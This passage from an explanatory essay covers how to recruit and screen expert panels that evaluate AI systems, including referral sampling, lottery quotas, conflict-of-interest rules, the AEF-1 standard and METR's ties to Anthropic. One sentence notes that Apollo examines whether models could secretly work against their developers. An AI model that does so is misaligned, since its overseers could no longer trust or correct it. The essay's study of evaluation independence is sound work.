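A random draw also cannot add people whom the participants don't know. In the running example, close clinicians name other close clinicians 86 per cent of the time. Suppose that only 70 per cent of their contacts are close, and the difference comes from how they choose whom to name. Suppose also that 13 per cent of distant clinicians' contacts are close. Drawing at random from complete lists of their contacts would then reduce the expected number of close members from 22 to about 16, which is still far too many.

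Mouw and Verdery (2012), in *Network Sampling with Memory*, go further by combining everyone's contacts into a single list. Their method has two stages:

- **Search.** The researchers look for participants with many contacts whom no one else has named. These participants may be bridges to an unexplored part of the network, so the researchers interview some of those contacts next.
- **List.** Once they have explored the network, the researchers draw from everyone named so far. They adjust the draw so that people named late have the same overall chance of selection as people named early.

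In simulations on 162 school and university networks, the average design effect was 1.16, so a sample of 500 would be about as precise as a random sample of 430. This is far more precise than ordinary respondent-driven sampling.

The method has worked in the field at least once. Merli, Mouw and colleagues used it to survey Chinese immigrants in part of North Carolina, and the results agreed well with official survey data (*Using Social Networks to Sample Migrants*, 2022). However, one of the method's inventors took part in that test, and a French team had more trouble using it.

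*From theory to practice* (Santos and Charrance, 2024) describes a survey of Chinese immigrants in the Paris region. After 501 interviews, the survey still had not met the conditions for leaving the search stage, so it never reached the stage that evens out people's chances of selection. Participants named an average of 3.37 contacts out of a possible six. One interviewer noticed that the software favoured short lists and started collecting only one to three names per person, which got her new interviews with less work. The pandemic also made people harder to reach and less willing to recommend friends.

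Some of these problems would be smaller with experts. Clinicians have less reason than undocumented immigrants to hide whom they know, and the organiser can add contacts from hospital staff pages and lists of co-authors. But 30 people's contacts would cover only a small part of a large profession. She would need to ask perhaps several hundred clinicians for names before inviting anyone, and then draw the panel from the combined list.

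### Requests that avoid closed circles

Many field researchers already ask participants to recruit different types of people if possible. Khabbazian and colleagues propose a more exact version, the anti-cluster request, which doesn't mention types. It relies on the fact that a person's acquaintances within a close circle usually know one another. A cardiologist and two colleagues from her department form a closed triangle, in which each knows the other two. A nurse she met on a volunteer project may know none of her colleagues, and is more likely to lead to a different part of the network.

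The organiser flips a coin to decide whether to ask a participant for contacts who know few of the participant's other contacts or for contacts who know many people the participant doesn't know. The organiser doesn't need to know whether the network is divided by employer, specialty or opinion, and participants don't have to list everyone they know.

An invented example shows how the first request works. A clinician has ten eligible contacts. Eight work at her hospital and all know one another, while the other two work elsewhere and know none of her other contacts. If she chose at random, she would name an outsider 20 per cent of the time. In the mathematical model of the request, she considers every pair of her contacts who don't know each other, picks one pair at random and then names one of the two people. There are 16 pairs of a colleague and an outsider, and one pair made up of the two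 outsiders. The chance that she names an outsider is therefore

$$\frac{16 \times \frac{1}{2} + 1}{17} \approx 0.53$$

The gain can be larger in a deeply divided network. Khabbazian and colleagues analysed two groups of equal size in which people know nearly everyone in their own group and almost no one in the other. With ordinary nominations, the second eigenvalue approaches 1, so the seeds' influence hardly fades. With anti-cluster requests, it approaches one third, well below Rohe's threshold if each person makes two referrals.

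In simulated networks of 2,000 people in 50 communities, anti-cluster requests made little difference when at least half of people's ties led outside their own community. When fewer than half did, the requests produced more representative samples. In simulations on four real networks of school friendships, when anti-cluster requests were used to sample 5 per cent of pupils, estimates of the share of boys often varied about as little as estimates from ordinary samples of 10 per cent.

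Those school simulations let each person recruit three others and allowed people to enter the sample more than once. When the researchers ruled out repeats and allowed only one or two referrals per person, the referral chains often died out early. Referrals among experts would face the same restrictions.

Simulated people also follow instructions perfectly, whereas real participants may misunderstand an anti-cluster request or find it too much trouble, and then give fewer names. The researchers therefore say the requests need field studies before anyone relies on them. For a small expert panel, trying one carries little risk as long as the organiser doesn't assume that it has worked.

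For clinicians, the first request could read: "Please name someone who could judge this chatbot's advice and whom few of your colleagues know." The organiser can check whether people are following the request by comparing their answers with staff and co-author lists.

The request may still produce nominees who think like the nominator. A cardiologist might name an old classmate who now works in another city. None of her current colleagues know him, but he learned medicine from the same teachers and may judge the chatbot as she does. The organiser could add a second question: "Who has disagreed with you at work about when patients need to see a doctor?" Nominators can answer this by recalling an actual disagreement, which is safer than guessing their friends' opinions.

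### How quotas fail

A panel can meet every quota and still be one-sided. Suppose the head of clinical safety wants 15 doctors and 15 nurses, and fills both quotas through the unsteered chains that start with two clinicians close to the company. If doctors and nurses are equally likely to be close to the company, about 73 per cent of each group will be, or 11 of the 15, for a total of 22 of the panel's 30 members.

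A quota for distant clinicians would correct that number, but she would still choose which ones to include. Suppose the panel has nine close and 21 distant members. If she chose fairly and a quarter of the distant members accepted the wait-at-home advice, the panel would reject it by about 18 to 12. If she chose the mildest critics she could find, so that half of the distant members accepted the advice, the panel would approve it by about 17 to 13. She might do this unintentionally by preferring people who seemed pleasant to work with.

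American pollsters had a similar problem in the presidential election of 1948. The three main polling organisations, Crossley, Gallup and Roper, all used quota samples, and all predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. According to *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, their forecasts for Truman were 45, 44 and 38 per cent of the vote, and he won with 50. CBS News explains that interviewers had to find set numbers of men and women, young and old people, and people of high and low status, but could choose more or less whom they liked within those groups. An interviewer can fill a quota for people of low status with the most approachable ones, who may vote differently from the rest.

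Quotas may not have caused the whole error. Time magazine reported after the election that George Gallup blamed voters who had returned to Truman from a third candidate, Henry Wallace, and undecided voters who had chosen Truman. Elmo Roper had been so sure of the result that on 9 September he said he would publish no more figures unless something changed significantly. A panel set up by the Social Science Research Council, an academic body, to review the polls nevertheless recommended ending quotas and using random selection at every stage.

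An expert panel can keep its quotas if a lottery fills them. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The organiser divides the candidates into cells and draws the required number from each at random, as in this illustrative plan:

| | Close | Distant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Nurses | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 9 | 21 | 30 |

She should draw reserves at the same time and invite them in the order drawn when someone declines. Otherwise, she could keep replacing people until she had the panel she wanted.

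The lottery needs many more candidates than places. If only 12 distant nurses are available for 11 places, whoever supplied the 12 names has already chosen almost the whole group. The number of cells also has to stay small. Dividing candidates by four yes-or-no characteristics produces 16 cells, which leaves an average of fewer than two places per cell on a panel of 30.

Quotas for opinions need particular care. If the organiser reserves 12 places for clinicians who accept the wait-at-home advice and 18 for those who object, she has largely decided the vote on that question before the panel meets. The quotas may still help the panel find flaws or explain the disagreement, but the organiser can't use the vote to estimate how many clinicians accept the advice.

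### Balanced numbers or fair-minded experts

Forum AI, a company that uses experts to evaluate how AI models handle politically sensitive topics and breaking news, objects to relying on quotas at all. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, it says it wants a representative group and accepts that no one is completely neutral. But it argues that aiming for "a perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding experts who understand several points of view and present them fairly. It compares the attitude it looks for to that of a federal judge hearing a case.

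Balancing the opinions on a panel does not guarantee useful evaluations. If 15 clinicians approved every answer that saved patients a visit and 15 rejected every such answer, the panel would split evenly each time, and the developer would learn nothing about which answers were dangerous. Thirty clinicians who could change their minds about individual answers would be far more useful, even if 18 of them had started on one side.

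Whoever decides which experts are fair-minded has opinions too. The head of clinical safety will probably find it easier to see care and balance in a colleague who shares her assumptions. A clinician who thinks a chatbot should never tell a patient to wait may seem dogmatic to her, while one who thinks it is usually acceptable seems reasonable. If she judges fair-mindedness by impression, she could end up with much the same panel as if she had asked her friends.

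As another safeguard, Forum AI chooses experts with public reputations, who have more to lose if they give in to pressure. That may protect them from a company that wants a favourable verdict, but not from assumptions shared by everyone whose respect they value. Forum AI also mixes types of expert, such as academics, investigative journalists and former policymakers. They will notice different errors, although a journalist and a policymaker can belong to the same political circle. Forum AI has a commercial interest in its way of choosing experts, and its article gives no results that would allow a comparison with a balanced panel.

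An organiser could rely less on impressions of candidates' fair-mindedness by testing it. Each candidate would write the best case for the side they reject, and people who hold that position would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The organiser would then draw the panel by lottery from those who passed, with the same quotas for close and distant clinicians. The test would favour people who write well, and the organiser would have to find markers on both sides without relying on her own friends. But candidates who failed could see why, and outsiders could check the marking.

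## Screening experts for ties to the developer

An organiser can run separate lotteries for close and distant clinicians only if she knows which group each candidate belongs to. Most of that information has to come from the candidates. But people forget old consulting work, and they may not mention a recent job offer unless there is a question about it on the form. The form therefore needs precise questions, and someone has to check the answers against staff lists, publications and company announcements.

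### What to ask, and how far back

These rules would suit the illustrative chatbot panel.

| Tie to the developer | Period | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Job, job offer or talks about a job | Now, and until the panel reports | Exclude |
| Shares, options or patent income, including a partner's or dependent child's | Now | Exclude |
| Past job or paid consulting | Five years | No vote; exclude anyone who worked on the chatbot |
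| Research grant, or an employer that relies on the developer's money | Five years | No vote |
| Partner, close relative or housemate on the developer's staff | Now | Exclude |
| Friend, co-author or former colleague on the developer's staff | Five years | Disclose, and count as close |
| Any of these ties to a competing developer | Same periods | Same response, unless too few candidates remain |
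| Nomination | This recruitment | Record who made it |

The running example already uses a five-year limit to define close clinicians. This is slightly stricter than the rule at *PNAS*, an American science journal, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper (quoted in Joe Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026).

Asking about a longer period catches more ties, including some that no longer matter. A nurse who did two days of paid consulting four years ago has little reason to please the company now, but a doctor who left the company's clinical team last spring may be judging decisions she helped to make. The organiser should therefore ask for the dates, the amount of money and the kind of work, because a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish these two cases.

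The questions about money can follow American rules for federally funded health research. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy*, which applies those rules at one health organisation, covers consulting fees, shares, stock options, patents and royalties. Staff must also report the interests of a spouse or domestic partner and of dependent children. The chatbot organiser might add siblings and parents, since a candidate could give her shares to a sister before filling in the form.

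Being nominated by the company's medical director is no reason to exclude anyone, so the organiser only needs to record it.

Candidates should fill in the disclosure form before selection, confirm their answers when they start work and report any change until the panel publishes. A form completed only once would miss a job offer made during the evaluation. The organiser could also ask members not to take work from the developer for a year afterwards, although this would be a heavy demand in a field with few employers.

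### Disclosure, limited roles and exclusion

If a panel only discloses its members' ties to the developer, readers have to work out how much each tie matters. Most readers can't, so some ties require more than disclosure. But excluding everyone with a tie would deprive the panel of a lot of knowledge.

Universities and medical societies often choose something in between. UC Merced's *Committee on Research (COR)* lists several steps a conflicted member can take: tell the chair, leave for part of the discussion, not vote, or withdraw completely. It offers the milder ones because well-informed discussions are the most useful. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines for heart disease, similarly let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A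 tie to the maker of a competing drug or device also counts as relevant.

No table can cover every case, but METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has a useful test for cases it leaves out. Its staff write down the full details of a possible conflict, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

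The test covers ties that nobody thought to list. But METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and they already know and trust the colleague. An organiser could instead remove the names and show the description to a few real outsiders.

### AEF-1 and its critics

AI evaluators have begun to write their own conflict-of-interest rules. The best known is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Evaluators who would have to follow the standard had a large part in writing it. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at the evaluator Transluce (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), and METR staff contributed to the standard (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

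In his second essay, published in December 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, at about 19 pages, is weaker than the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. He notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades.

His clearest objection concerns employment. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone who has just finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

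- **Job talks.** One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, while working on an assessment of the company that METR published in November 2026. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell readers. The example reveals a gap in the checklist, and METR's broader disclosure filled it.
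- **A recent employer.** Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report published in May 2026 that evaluated OpenAI, among others. Bak-Coleman writes that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. METR lists Cunningham among its technical staff. The answer on simultaneous work would have been correct, but a look-back period like that of *PNAS* would have required more.
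- **Past consulting.** A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion, and whom the company lists as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. If Bak-Coleman's account is right, this is the tie that most needed attention, because the researcher had helped to assess the model before its release.

None of these examples shows that a tie changed a finding. People who leave a company may even judge it more harshly than strangers do. But readers can't allow for bias in either direction unless they know about the tie.

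Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its evaluators in November 2026, so the possible bias would be against OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the evaluation. Bak-Coleman concedes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

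He also criticises the standard for how it treats family, friends and colleagues, and for not mentioning donors who own shares in AI companies. He thinks it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back either.

AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and an honest evaluator could reasonably take that to include job talks or a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman objects that no specific question would prompt her to disclose them. This is a weakness, since people are poor judges of which of their own ties matter. A look-back period, a question about job talks and a wider definition of family would easily fix it, adding perhaps half a page.

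AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers the AEF-1 standard as one example of suitable terms and adds that "far more work will be necessary". The letter asks that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators working inside them, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the project wrote to point him to AEF-1, which led to his second essay.

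### METR's ties to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company and named METR as an example. Critics soon disputed METR's independence, pointing out how much it has in common with Anthropic. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

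METR and the newsletter writer SE Gyges agree on most of the facts about METR staff's ties to AI companies. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has written that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges credits METR with candour for this statement but thinks it understates the problem. Gyges argues that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that METR might have to withdraw if it followed the same rule.

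The facts about METR's funding are less settled. METR says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access for its evaluations and other research. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It names many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

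That last rule seems to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier version that ruled out only senior decision-makers at the companies and kept such donations below half of METR's funding.

Critics say the money reaches METR indirectly. In September a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, alleged that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. The article also cites a *Forbes* report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025.

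Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker most often mentioned in the dispute. He wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete.

Bak-Coleman's broader version of the argument doesn't depend on tracing any particular donation. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator called itself "Cleaner Futures". He drew up his map of these connections with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections, so individual links deserve checking. But the general pattern of shared funders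 and staff moving between organizations is well supported, partly by the evaluators' own websites.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties don't make its findings too favorable. In May 2026, reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey the company relied on was weak evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It added that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

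However, both criticisms fit an outlook that METR and Anthropic share. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and Amodei wants the industry to slow down for much the same reason. A sceptic who thinks such fears exaggerated would not be reassured by METR reporting faster progress than Anthropic had admitted. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and some investors may have welcomed the news. So although the criticisms are good evidence against simple favouritism, they are weak evidence against a shared outlook. A better test would be to give the same internal records to a second team with different funders and a different view of the risks, and compare the two reports.

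### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

Even an evaluator who has no ties to the developer at the start may want to be hired again. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central pool. This suggests that how evaluators are assigned and paid matters at least as much as a disclosure form.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses | Remaining problem |
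|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator may want another contract |
| The evaluator's donors | The developer, by granting access | Donors may own shares, and access can end |
| A pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | The companies may run it together |
| A public body | The public body | It needs money, expertise and legal powers |

Anthropic uses the first two arrangements. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture depends less on any one customer than a small evaluator would. But the Forum's letter also includes a question about whether the two organisations have other significant business together, and a large consultancy has to answer it for its whole company.

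METR takes no payment from Anthropic. In October 2026 six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

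Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it makes SecureBio's future access depend on the company whose work it is judging. Bak-Coleman makes the same complaint about AEF-1.

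Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team also works behind a barrier that hides the team's work even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, though this protects Anthropic's secrets more than METR's independence.

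OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may not ask for redactions only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

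Even a fully independent evaluator may learn very little if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to talk whichever account is right.

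Both companies chose their own evaluators. METR works inside both, so the same circle of people will shape what the public learns about two competing developers. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to "incorporate differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" by embedding several organisations and letting them publish where their conclusions differ. OpenAI's four evaluators meet part of this request, since they will study different questions. But organisations that study different questions seldom get the chance to contradict one another, and these four may still share funders and former colleagues. Two teams from separate circles working on the same question would reveal more about how outlook affects an evaluator's conclusions.

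A pooled fund would weaken the link between giving a developer a favourable report and winning its next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start it with money from its founding members. An industry body is well placed to collect the money but a poor choice to appoint the evaluators, because the companies might all prefer the same undemanding firm. The fund could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators and choose one by lottery for each assessment.

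The law has so far left most of these choices to the companies. In September 2026, President Trump presented a voluntary accord under which companies would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Hiring one of California's designated verification organisations is also optional. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by specifying when an independent assessment is needed, although Tech Policy Press points out that there is no suitable way to fund such work yet.

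The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Draft rules would give it access to a model's internal parameters and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees, according to comments on the draft by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. With these powers, evaluators would not have to fear losing access. The Commission would still have to find evaluators, and public appointments raise questions too, such as whether the UN panel is independent of the governments that appointed it.

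For the chatbot panel, a professional body such as a college of physicians could hold the developer's money, apply the screening rules and run the lottery. The developer would pay the full cost in advance, so it couldn't withdraw the fees if early results were bad. It would supply the chatbot and answer technical questions. It could also challenge a candidate for a stated reason, but the professional body would decide whether the reason was good enough.

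### When most qualified people have ties

The main objection to strict screening is that it may leave nobody to do the work. Few people know how to test the most advanced AI systems, and many of them learned how at the companies that build them. Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its successful fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

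Counting ties to competitors could make the shortage acute. Suppose that only 60 people can test a model for some rare danger and that all of them have recently worked for one of four developers, 15 for each. Counting only ties to the developer under test leaves 45 candidates, but also counting ties to its competitors, as the heart associations' rule does, leaves none. The organiser would have to accept some ties to competitors and should then spread them evenly, with five people from each of the other three companies on a panel of 15. This keeps any one competitor from dominating the panel, though it doesn't remove views shared across the industry.

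The objection is much weaker for other tasks. A nurse can see that a chatbot has missed the signs of a stroke without having worked at an AI company. Even for the rare danger, running the test and judging the results take different skills. Former employees could build the test and show where a model might hide a problem, while statisticians, security engineers from other industries or safety inspectors decide what the results justify. These outsiders would need training and would sometimes miss a technical point, but they might also ask why a company accepts a certain failure rate, which insiders may have stopped asking.

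Some panels let people with ties to the developer provide information but not vote. How well this works depends on the panel's task. A panel looking for flaws needs few votes, because if a former employee shows the system giving a dangerous answer, the flaw is real whatever her motives. If she reports finding nothing, someone without ties should repeat the search.

Excluding people with ties from voting makes sense when the panel has to win public trust, but it can distort an estimate of professional opinion. In the running example, it would replace a possible bias towards the developer with a definite one against it. Nine of the 30 clinicians are close to the developer, and three-quarters of them accept the chatbot's wait-at-home advice, compared with a quarter of the rest. If none of the nine voted, about 25 per cent of the votes would favour the advice, although 40 per cent of the profession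 accepts it.

A narrower rule does less damage. Suppose three of the nine have worked for the company or taken its money, while the other six merely know its staff or work at hospitals that tried out the chatbot. If only the three lose their votes, and their opinions are typical of close clinicians, the expected share in favour is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.75 + 21 \times 0.25}{27} \approx 0.36$$

That is close to the true figure. The organiser could also publish the result with and without the three, so that readers can see whether excluding them mattered.

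People who can't vote can still influence the voting members. A former employee who spends an hour explaining the chatbot's design may affect the result more than she would have by voting. One remedy is to take her evidence in writing, together with a reply from someone who has no ties to the developer, and to let the voting members question both people.

### Views that a disclosure form misses

A form can ask about friendship, but many existing rules don't. Transformer, a publication about AI, bars reporters from covering a company if they have a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works there. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) limits disclosure to romantic or financial relationships, and gives friendship as an example of what it leaves out. This is understandable, since friendships are hard to define and reporters need sources, but in a small field it leaves out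 many of the connections between people.

Transformer tells its readers that it sees a real chance that AI will soon reshape society, and that such technology could bring large risks. METR's mission statement also discloses the organisation's outlook, though individual staff may disagree with it. These disclosures let readers allow for a point of view that a list of payments would not reveal.

An expert panel could collect the same information from each candidate with a questionnaire. For the chatbot, five or six items would take about ten minutes to answer, and most would come from the organiser's list of disputed questions. One item could be whether the candidate expects medical chatbots to do more good than harm over the next five years. The questionnaire should not cover the company's own product, because candidates who predicted a verdict on it might then feel bound to that verdict.

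The best time to ask candidates for their opinions is before selection and before anyone has seen the chatbot's answers. A clinician asked later may describe her earlier opinion in a way that fits her verdict. Asking early also shows how common each opinion is among the candidates before selection. If 40 per cent of them accept advice to wait at home, fewer than one in 100 random panels of 30 would contain 19 or more who do. An organiser who found 19 on her panel would have good reason to review how she chose its members, even if none of the 30 had disclosed a tie to the developer.

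The same answers could help someone rig the panel. If 60 of 150 candidates accepted the advice, a developer that saw their answers could fill all 30 places with people who agree with it, without choosing anyone connected to the company. A disclosure form would be much less useful for this because it doesn't record opinions. A campaign group in charge of recruitment could also use the answers to choose only people who disagree with the developer.

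Candidates can manipulate the questionnaire too. A doctor who wants a place may hide a strong opinion if she thinks the organiser wants moderates, or invent one if she hears that critics are scarce. Others may worry that an employer or funder will see their answers. Forum AI uses only named experts, which makes their financial and professional ties easier to look up, but an expert whose name is on every answer may write what her colleagues expect to read.

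Some precautions reduce these dangers. The professional body that runs the lottery would hold the answers, hide them from the developer and the person who invites the members, and publish only totals. It would put the selection rule in writing before the first reply arrived, and candidates would know from the start what the answers were for and when they would be deleted. The lottery would ignore the answers. The professional body would use them only to describe the panel and to check whether chance had made it very one-sided. If so, it could draw a completely new panel, provided that it had written down beforehand how one-sided was too much. It should never replace individual members, because whoever picked the replacements would again be choosing people for their opinions.

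## Measuring how closely connected the panel is

A disclosure form shows how each expert is connected to the developer, but not how the experts are connected to one another. Thirty clinicians could all declare no ties to the developer even if 12 of them had trained under the same professor. The best time to check for connections among the experts is after selection and before the panel starts work, when the organiser can still change the membership and nobody knows how the members will vote.

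### A table of ties

The organiser first makes a table with a row for every pair of members. A panel of 30 has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. The columns record different kinds of tie, with the same five-year limit as the disclosure form.

| Tie | Where to find it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Publication databases | A paper with hundreds of authors links people who have never met |
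| Shared employer | Staff lists and CVs | A national health service may employ most of the profession |
| Shared funder | Grant records and acknowledgements in papers | One public funder may support nearly everyone |
| Common nominator | Recruitment records | Someone may have suggested a name without the organiser writing it down |

A tie that links almost everyone is no use for comparing panels. She should therefore count people who work at the same hospital, not everyone in the same health service. She can then calculate three things:

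- the share of pairs with at least one tie
- the largest share of members who trace back to one nominator, directly or through a chain of nominations
- each member's distance from the developer's staff, counted in co-authorship steps as in the *PLOS ONE* study

The share of members within two steps of the staff is easier to use than an average distance, because some members will have no known connection to the staff.

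In a small specialty, half of all pairs may have worked together no matter who chose the panel, so the organiser needs a comparison. She can have a computer draw 10,000 panels of 30 at random from the candidate list, with the same quotas as the real panel, and make the same calculations for each. If only 50 of the 10,000 have at least as many connected pairs as the real panel, chance is unlikely to explain the real panel's number.

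Suppose the list has 150 candidates, 45 of them close to the developer, and that 30 per cent of pairs of close clinicians share a tie, compared with 5 per cent of all other pairs. Random panels would average about 31 connected pairs, or 7 per cent of all pairs on the panel, and most would have between 20 and 45. The illustrative panel that grew from two close seeds, with 22 close members, would have about 80 connected pairs, or 18 per cent. Almost certainly none of the 10,000 random panels would have that many.

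The organiser needs the simulation because the pairs share members. A professor who has worked with everyone else on the panel adds 29 connected pairs, so a margin of error calculated as if the 435 pairs were independent would be too narrow.

The same draws can also show whether one nominator's candidates are overrepresented. If 30 of the 150 candidates trace back to one person, a random panel would include about six of them, so a panel with 15 would need an explanation.

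The comparison fails if the candidate list came from the same nominations as the panel. The random panels would be just as closely connected, and the real one would look normal. She needs a list from outside the chain, such as a professional register or the bylines of relevant papers. She should also choose her main measure in advance, because if she ran 12 unrelated tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, an ordinary panel would fail at least one 46 per cent of the time.

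### Three Italian research panels

Italy regularly assesses its universities' research. In *Is the panel fair?*, Baccini and Re (2025) compared the panels that judged economics, statistics and business in three of these assessments. The board of the government's evaluation agency chose the first two panels. The third was drawn by lottery, so Baccini and Re used it as a control.

Three networks for each panel linked members through the papers they had written together, the journals they had published in, and the institutions they belonged to, including universities, research centres and newspapers. The journals and newspapers are useful because they can link people who have never worked together but have a similar approach to economics. A panel on AI risks could use the journal network to check whether its members came mostly from AI safety or AI ethics, two fields whose researchers rarely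 write papers together.

Baccini and Re found that the members of the two appointed panels were much more closely connected than those of the third. They conclude that the two appointed panels were unfair, and that this made the results of their assessments unfair too. They argue that a panel can meet every formal requirement on gender and affiliation and still fail to represent the field's different methods and schools.

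This is better evidence than most studies of panels have, because the board could not have steered the lottery. But the third panel is an imperfect control. The 2024 preprint of *Is the panel fair?* explains that the lottery used quotas and drew from 350 candidates, none of them affiliated with a foreign institution. That restriction alone could have changed the number of ties. The overall density of co-authorship (the share of possible links that exist) also supports the opposite conclusion, so the conclusion depends partly on which network features one compares.

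A single lottery can also produce an unusually connected or unconnected panel by chance. Simulating thousands of random draws from the 350 names would have shown how unusual the appointed panels were.

A count of ties is even weaker evidence of unfair results than of an unfair panel, because it doesn't show that the members scored anyone's work wrongly. However, Baccini and De Nicolao (2021) describe one way a close group affected the results in economics and statistics. The same scholars developed the journal ranking used to score articles, managed the peer reviews, and formed the small groups that settled each article's final score. The journal ranking and the peer reviews agreed more closely there than in other fields, which Baccini and De Nicolao attribute mainly to the small groups. Baccini worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

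### Why nomination records can't reveal homophily

Even careful records of who nominated whom are not enough on their own to measure homophily. In the running example, close clinicians name other close clinicians 86 per cent of the time. The records would look the same whether 86 per cent of their eligible contacts were close and they chose among them at random, or only 70 per cent were close and they preferred to name close ones.

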